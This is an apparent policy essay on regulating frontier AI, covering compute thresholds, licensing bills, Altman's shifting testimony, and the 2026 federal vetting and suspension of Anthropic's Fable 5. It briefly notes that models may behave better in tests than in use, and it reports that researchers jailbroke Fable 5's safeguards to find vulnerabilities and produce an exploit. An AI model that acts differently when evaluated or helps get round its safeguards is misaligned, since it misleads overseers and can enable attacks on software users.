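The best-known critique of compute thresholds comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time and a clearer way to count operations. It also suggests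 other ways to choose which models to examine, which could replace or supplement compute thresholds.

Her opponents concede much of the point. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because three loose connections link the two. More compute makes a model better at predicting text. Better prediction usually brings more abilities, though some appear suddenly and a few get worse. More abilities usually mean more danger, but the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research marks the 10^26 threshold as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047 chose it to cover the models that would follow GPT-4.

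Specialised biology models are the clearest gap. According to Heim and Koessler, they need about a hundredth of the compute of a general model, so a threshold set for chatbots misses them. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. But as Pistillo and colleagues observe, a general model below 10^26 could be trained on every known protein sequence and still fall under neither threshold, because most of its training data would be something else.

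This objection is close to decisive against a permit or a ban at a fixed number, which would stop harmless large models and let dangerous small ones through. It is much weaker against a filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a company wrongly caught by a registration rule does some unnecessary paperwork. The models a filter misses are a real problem, but removing the filter wouldn't catch them either, so they are an argument for a separate rule on biology models.

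### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, the performance of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched with a third of that in 2024, a ninth in 2025 and a twenty-seventh, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026. An equally capable model would therefore fall below the American threshold within a year and the European one within three.

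The true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That works out at 2.8 times a year, and anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed at about four times in January 2025. The spread makes a large difference after three years:

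| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.8× (low end of Ho's range) | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.8× (Ho's central estimate) | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3× (the example above) | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4× (Amodei's guess) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5.3× (high end of Ho's range) | 7 × 10^23 |

The model would still be above the European threshold at the low end of the range, but at only about a fifteenth of it at the high end. Ho's data end in 2023, so none of these figures measures what has happened since.

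Ball's example suggests a faster rate. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and 18 months later models with 8 billion matched it on important benchmarks. Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the reduction in compute, because GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 29 times less. Even that figure probably overstates the reduction, since matching GPT-4 on a few benchmarks is easier than matching it at everything.

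Whether a fixed compute threshold works depends on its purpose. If the aim is to detect new dangers when they first appear, it can work for years, because the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year and the newest models keep crossing it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument, noting that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, a fixed threshold fails, and it fails sooner the faster algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability.

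Both sides recognize that adjusting the compute threshold is difficult. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run now produces the same abilities, but also a reason to raise it, because more universities and start-ups can now build models worth regulating, and overseeing all of them would be expensive. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a dilemma and want officials to review the threshold at least every couple of months. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress let an agency change it first and take public comments afterwards. They also recommend fixed review dates, because federal agencies are more likely to review a rule when the law gives them a deadline. These ideas are sensible, but they require an expert agency with considerable discretion, which is what many of the critics least want. In California, SB 53 has a state department recommend changes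 every year and leaves the decision to the legislature, which is more democratic but likely to be slower.

Gains in training efficiency weaken a compute-based ban much more than a compute-based filter. If efficiency tripled annually, governments enforcing the proposed moratorium at 10^24 FLOP would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 22 A100 chips can perform that much computation in a week. The efficiency trend may not last five years, but if it came close, the authorities would have to police machines that a small company or a university department can afford.

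### Reasoning and distillation

OpenAI's o1 models exposed a different weakness, because they perform better when they use more computation on each answer, and that computation does not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, the smaller version, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball also thinks the bill was becoming outdated before it could become law.

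Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at run time can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then do roughly the work of one trained with 10^26. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that these gains can level off, so a GPT-4-level model might make poor use of 100,000 times more run-time computation. The extra computation also makes every answer cost more, but a person planning one serious attack may need far fewer answers than a company with millions of customers.

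In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its open reasoning model, R1, performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, which made R1 an awkward case for defenders of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler had written in 2024 that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations, a judgment that now looks too confident.

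Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers and ends up nearly as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos advise regulators to assume that reusing a model this way can cut training compute by up to 90%. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distillation may not avoid regulation in Europe, where officials can also classify a model by its abilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

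A rule for run-time computation is harder to write. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take it into account, but then the same model could fall under the law or outside it depending on how long a user let it work on an answer. If the user had downloaded the model, its developer would never know whether the law applied.

What counts as training is also disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or used in a run that crashed and had to restart. They also ask what would happen to the definition if models kept learning after release. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run because they assumed that later stages added little, usually about 1 percent. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected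 them to grow. Both the EU and SB 53 count more than the main run. An error of this size is tolerable if the threshold is used as a filter. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a 20 percent miscount is equivalent to about seven weeks of growth. The error would matter much more to a company if the threshold determined whether it had to wait for a permit.

Ball adds that a developer might split a training run among several data centres, so that no single site handles more than a fragment. This would undermine rules that make data centres check on customers who train large models, and it would help anyone trying to evade a ban. But splitting the run doesn't change the developer's total compute, so an honest company would still have to report it.

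This objection undermines the filter itself more than the other three do. A law that relies on training compute alone will miss models like o1-mini and R1, which are the sort it was written to find. The law needs another way to cover such models, such as the Commission's power to designate a model, or duties that attach to the company.

### Falling costs

Computing also gets cheaper, so a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will eventually cover smaller firms. Under an optimistic assumption about rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, cost about $70 million in 2024, and that 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, cost $7 million. The amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, reaching the American threshold in 2031 will cost what reaching the European one cost in 2024.

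About 20 models seemed to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 the higher one. The paper warns that this growth could overwhelm regulators as well as burden developers. But a large company may train several models in a year, so the 81 models may come from fewer than 81 companies, and not all of those would be start-ups.

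SB 1047's $100 million minimum largely answered this objection because, as Ball acknowledged, it raised the compute threshold automatically as prices fell. But it made the problem of better algorithms worse. If $100 million buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and each operation achieves three times as much, the effective compute a model needs to fall under the law rises about fourfold each year, so the minimum protects small firms by exempting increasingly powerful models.

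### Regulating the company

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies instead of sorting models. They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House, and it was published afterward, in July 2025. Their sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and that lawmakers could use spending on computing instead.

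They think AI companies are more like banks than drugmakers. A regulator can approve a drug once, because the pills don't become riskier when the manufacturer runs into trouble. A bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight through its own carelessness, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, an AI company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of any model. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold.

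Regulating companies rather than models also avoids some tedious legal arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The law can require a company to report any dangerous new abilities at regular intervals, whatever it calls its products. The trigger doesn't determine how strict the law is. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that lawmakers could attach anything from publication of safety information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

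Spending is also a proxy, and a company could try to divide it among subsidiaries. The authors reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that very few companies are large enough to try.

California combined the two approaches less than three months later. SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier developers, then reserves its heavier duties for those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. New York's final RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The revenue test largely answers the complaint about small firms, at least for the most expensive duties, but revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it sells anything, as Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist,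 set out to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test would cover such a company once it spent enough. SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework, but would require it to report incidents once it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

SB 53 also keeps one weakness of the older bills. Its safety frameworks cover a company's frontier models, which the law defines by training compute, so a small model that reasons well can fall outside them even when its developer is subject to the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's full proposal would close that gap for the largest companies.

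It would not help much if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, as the efficiency figures suggest they might. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to this. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They also concede that strict rules on who may possess and use powerful models could conceivably become necessary, though such rules would seriously restrict personal liberty and might not work unless other countries joined in.

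## Proposals for licences and a new AI agency, 2023–2024

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the law must also specify what their developers have to do. In 2023, the most discussed proposal in Washington was to require developers to get a licence from a new federal agency. Both safety advocates and some of the largest AI companies asked for this.

### Sam Altman's two positions

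Altman made his request at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a specialist commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence, even if that put a company out of business. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would have the agency license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

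Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies, wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about a new agency, and said only that she would "potentially" accept licences for some tools. The senators were more enthusiastic, and the law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats as supporters of a federal AI agency.

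Altman had reversed his position by May 2025, when he testified to a different Senate committee under a Republican majority. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, Altman said it could be helpful but he didn't think it was needed. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, said that the discussion in Congress had moved from reining in AI to building it.

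Critics had said Altman took his first position to keep out competitors. That theory doesn't explain his reversal well, because OpenAI was much bigger in 2025 and had more to protect. The reversal fits better with the theory that he tells each Congress roughly what it wants to hear. In June 2026 OpenAI changed course again and published a blueprint for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wanted Congress to adopt the main state laws on frontier AI as federal law and then stop states from adding their own. It also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models.

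### The Center for AI Policy's bill

Altman never published a draft law, but the Center for AI Policy published one in the spring of 2024. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act shows what a licensing system might involve.

The group had already struggled to decide which models to cover. It had been telling readers that its rules would affect only a few large laboratories, but in 2023 its proposed definition of frontier AI included models trained on more than a trillion tokens of text. Meta had trained its open Llama 2 models on two trillion, and thousands of people were adapting them. One critic searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 3,276 results for "Llama-2". As the critic read the proposal, each of those models would have needed a government review. Hobbyists' image generators were also likely to exceed the threshold soon.

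A member of the group conceded much of this. The group dropped the test based on training data and changed its claim to say that the rules would also affect people working with the large laboratories' models. It promised to exempt existing open models and to introduce tiers, so that less capable models would face reporting duties rather than licences. These changes mattered, since the largest Llama 2 model fell just below the lowest compute threshold in the 2024 bill. Meta used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train it, by the usual formula.

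*A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a long and mostly favourable commentary, goes through that bill section by section. It had four tiers:

| Level of concern | Models covered | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium | Trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, but not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test the model monthly, and stop and report if it scores 80% on a listed benchmark |
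| High | Able to pose a major security risk, or at or near the frontier | Obtain permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | For the new agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

Each permit would have covered a particular set of hardware, model or group of users. A developer would have had to apply again to add a feature it hadn't mentioned in its training application. Three randomly chosen officials would have scored each application within 60 days, partly on the applicant's resources and reputation. A rejected developer could have gone to an appeal board and then to the courts.

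A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would have issued the permits. The president would have appointed its head with the Senate's consent. Its senior staff could not have owned AI stocks or worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. In an emergency, the president could have suspended permits, seized model weights or stopped all frontier AI work for up to a year before needing Congress's approval. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit would have faced 10 to 25 years in prison.

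The bill exempted existing systems and offered a form of under two pages for specialised tools such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars. Officials had to weigh the benefits of openness and could not reject an open model automatically, but they also had to score how well its developer could trace, monitor and shut down the model after release. A developer that has published its model's weights can do almost none of this. The commentary concluded that no open model in the high-concern tier could properly receive a permit, and it endorsed that result.

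Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, and drew attention to the agency's power to make rules. An agency normally can't reissue substantially the same rule after Congress strikes it down, but this bill would have let the agency try again after changing a single important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Courts could have set aside a stricter rule only if the agency had exceeded its authority or there was clear and convincing evidence that setting the rule aside posed no major security risk. Even the favourable commentary recommended removing the 20 percent clause. A reader of the commentary called the arrangement a one-way ratchet, because the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but had to justify loosening them.

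Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic of the bill, exaggerated when he said that it practically declared AI too frightening for the Constitution to apply. The clause he meant was unusual because it required judges, who don't normally rewrite laws, to amend an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it out. But they were to do this only as far as the Constitution allowed.

### Costs, caution and a growing remit

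The economic objection to licensing applies even to a well-drafted bill. Suppose a start-up has enough cash for one year and wants to build a frontier model. Under the bill it would have needed permits for hardware, training and deployment. If it applied for these one after another and each decision took 60 days, it would spend half the year waiting, while paying its staff and earning nothing. An established developer would wait just as long, but it could sell its older models in the meantime.

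Exempting small companies only partly answers this. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argued in 2023 that a start-up would have little incentive to grow past the size at which compliance costs begin. Licensing therefore does the most harm to a company that is about to challenge the leaders. A firm that can afford a frontier training run can also afford lawyers, so I expect fees and paperwork to matter less than delays in getting a licence.

 

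Officials also have reasons to be too cautious. An official who approves a model that later helps terrorists make a weapon will have to answer to Congress, but if she delays a model that would have helped chemists find a drug sooner, the patients who would have benefited never learn of it. Critics say this difference has made the Food and Drug Administration slow and nearly ended nuclear plant construction in America. Some people who fear AI accept the comparison. One reader of the commentary on the bill wrote that the new agency's purpose was to halt AI innovation much as the nuclear regulator had halted construction.

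This bias toward refusal is bad policy for ordinary software but sensible for a model that could help kill a million people. An agency that handles both will probably get one of them wrong, which is a good argument for keeping its remit narrow. But that is hard to do when the agency can redefine "high concern". The bill required officials to check every year whether their thresholds were adequate, but not whether they were still necessary. Ball's fear that threatened professions would pressure SB 1047's proposed division applies here too.

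Americans for Prosperity also saw licensing as a way to control speech, and asked whether a chatbot from a conservative search engine would get a licence. The worry is reasonable under a bill that let officials score an applicant's reputation. American constitutional law protects computer code as speech, and Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* noted that it was unclear how licences would fit with that protection.

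The group's last argument, like Thierer's, was that existing laws were enough to regulate AI. Four agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had said in April 2023 that they would enforce their laws against AI companies. But those laws don't require anyone to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, so the argument is stronger against a general AI regulator than against one for catastrophic risks.

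### The "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, during an argument on X with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sacks called the idea of an AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for tests and approval, and that this would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Amodei had argued that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted smaller companies or less capable models.

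Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, a column for Fortune. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argued that the public is better off with food-safety rules. He added that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. On China, he pointed out that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

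Kahn's examples show that competition can survive regulation, but they don't address the concern about queues. A restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish, whereas the Center for AI Policy's bill required a new permit for each substantial change to a high-concern model. The bill even allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide within 60 days. The China argument is weaker, because labelling rules don't show that Beijing would hold back its best models for safety tests. But Sacks offered no evidence that America would lose its lead by waiting two months. The effect of a delay would depend on how far ahead American developers were and whether they could keep using a model internally while they waited.

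### Drug approval as a model

Supporters of licensing often cite the FDA as proof that approval before release can work. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency's drug regulation, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

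The tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. The regulator demands more evidence than the firm would collect for itself, so the firm runs more and better tests. Drug companies make most of their profits from new products, so they also want to keep a good reputation with the officials who will judge the next one. Most of the expense comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

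This works for drugs because a molecule is a definite thing that stays the same after approval, and because regulators know which firms make drugs, can see when they run trials, and know where to look for harm. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, for example, and it happens often enough in trials for statisticians to estimate the risk.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Fine-tuning can change a model after approval, and other software can give it new abilities, so it is hard to say when an approved model has become a new one. Unlike a failed drug, a model can be dangerous even if its developer never releases it, because thieves can steal and use it. An agency might therefore have to control training as well as release, which would make it more intrusive than the FDA.

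Measuring the risk is the more serious difficulty. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate probabilities, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't consider a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. An approval based on such tests could therefore give false reassurance, and officials might refuse a model based on little more than unease.

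Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Of 85 follow-up studies that it required for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 five years later. AI rules would be easier to enforce in one respect, because cloud companies can notice a frontier training run. A small number of large developers would also be easier to supervise. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, because approval is practical in a concentrated industry, and critics fear that licensing would create one.

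Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. They point out that Congress began in 1906 with the power to remove bad drugs from sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulators could similarly start with incident reports and standard tests, and learn from them which dangers they can measure. The problem, as they acknowledge, is that a society may not recover from the first catastrophe well enough to learn from it. Their caution is also notable because Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a main source of money for AI safety work, funded the study.

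### Who wanted licences

Critics could fairly say in 2023 that a large part of the safety movement wanted licensing. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published an open letter that year called "AI Licensing for a Better Future". Carpenter and Ezell also list Microsoft and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, among those who proposed licences. Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed them too, in a joint framework for an AI law.

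The movement's main legislative effort soon shifted to SB 1047, which Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored and whose final text required no licence. The Center for AI Policy's bill had no sponsors in Congress when the group released it, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and it never became law. The group's later *Model Legislation* (2025) kept the permits, the new agency and the emergency powers, but based the permits on audits by independent private firms. It did not become law either.

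By 2026 most frontier AI bills were much less demanding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. These bills don't include licensing, so the argument that licensing is harmful doesn't apply to them.

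Critics can reply that disclosure is only the first step, and the history of drug regulation gives them some support. The favourable commentary on the 2024 bill also called permits for dangerous models part of any sane system, so some advocates still want them eventually. But Carpenter and Ezell found no general rule that regulation only grows, and Congress can pass a disclosure rule without agreeing to anything further. The Trump administration, rather than safety advocates, has brought the United States closest to licensing frontier models. In June 2026 it restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recounts.

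## Federal vetting of frontier models in 2026

Trump's advisers attacked the idea of licences for AI throughout 2025. The administration began to change its policy because of concerns about hacking, and by June 2026 the Commerce Department was deciding who could use two of Anthropic's models, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

### Mythos and the order Trump didn't sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology and financial companies access to the model to strengthen their defences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive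 Order*.

Sacks at first played down the danger of Anthropic's Mythos model. Dean Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks said Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem and later praised OpenAI for offering wider access to GPT-5.5, which Sacks considered about as capable as Mythos. Other officials were more alarmed, and by late May the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. He noted that GPT-5.5 had not received the same scrutiny, though it performed close to Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

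In early May CAISI announced that it would evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which future models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) observed in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration was close to adopting policies it had condemned under Biden. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

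The order that officials then drafted let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, that the draft put off the question of what to do if the tests found a model unsafe. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing when technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

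Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to object. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licence, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and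 may work with officials to choose those partners.

This trigger avoids the problems of compute thresholds because it depends on what a model can do. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30-day limit is also weaker than it seems, because the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no deadline for public release.

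Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks now supported the order, and NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. This overstates the clause, which means only that section 3 gives officials no power to license models. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. It also says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer who thought officials were licensing models anyway could not sue them for breaking the order.

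Two days after the signing, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, said that section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI" but that the rest of the section set up the structures a compulsory system would need. The government intervened eight days later without using any of those structures.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6

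On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic said it had worked with the American and British governments and private testers to attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

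At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. (Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.) Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific explanation of the danger.

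The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and no official is known to have publicly disputed the finding.

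Ball adds that before the directive, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, and it did not. He stresses that outsiders knew little about this exchange, including who in the government had seen the jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards), how serious it was, how clearly officials had explained it, and why Anthropic did not comply.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

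The companies' own choices explain part of what happened:

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What the company decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | No known order | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public |
| By late May | Reportedly blocked wider access to Mythos | Anthropic kept to its existing partners |
| 9 June | No known order | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not check nationality |
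| 25–26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed to a small preview |
| 26 June | Let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic restored their access |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both models | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on 1 July with a stricter classifier |
| 7 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 for general release | OpenAI released it on 9 July |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the Anthropic dispute with a letter saying a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or transfer them within a country, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So for 18 days the government had literally required a licence, under export law.

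Anthropic made concessions to get the models back. DW reported that the company had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests were right, honest users lost some help with debugging even though an attacker could get the same information from a weaker model.

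### Entry costs and false security

Free-market critics had objected while officials were still discussing an order. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an AEI article published two days after Hassett's interview, made the familiar argument that compliance costs protect the leading companies from start-ups. It added that a licence makes companies standardise their products to meet its terms, leaving them fewer ways to compete. The events of June and July don't test Lyons's argument, because the government intervened against two of the richest AI companies in the world.

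Daniel Lyons also argued that government approval would create a false sense of security. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he thought the risks of a model were harder to measure than those of a drug. He doubted that officials could certify a model as safe when developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Fable lends his doubt some support, since thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, still left a gap that Amazon's researchers found. That is a good reason not to treat approval as a guarantee, but testing is still worthwhile, because the same work also helped Anthropic build stronger safeguards than any it had used before.

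Lyons preferred Anthropic's approach in April, when it found the danger in its own tests and held the model back without a government mandate. He expected reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to keep other developers careful too. But this depends on every developer being as cautious as Anthropic, and it doesn't settle what should happen when a company thinks its safeguards are good enough and the government disagrees, as happened in June.

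### A licence without published rules

*Leviathan Waking*, which Ball published four days after the directive, begins with an imaginary country that has a large drug industry and no drug regulator. Its officials boast that they don't license medicines. When a new drug puts a few patients in hospital, the officials ban it indefinitely, and nobody can tell whether they want a remedy for that side effect, a remedy for all side effects or an apology.

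Ball contrasts this with the real FDA, which must base a refusal on grounds set out in law, explain it in writing and allow appeals that can end in court. He wants procedures to stand between politicians and companies, especially on technical questions, though he isn't asking for an "FDA for AI". In June, busy officials without much technical background had to judge how severe a jailbreak was in a product from a company many of them disliked.

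On 26 June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that events had confirmed his original reading of the executive order, which was that its nominally voluntary tests amounted to an involuntary licence. He said nobody knew how to qualify for one, and he thought even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with a public release.

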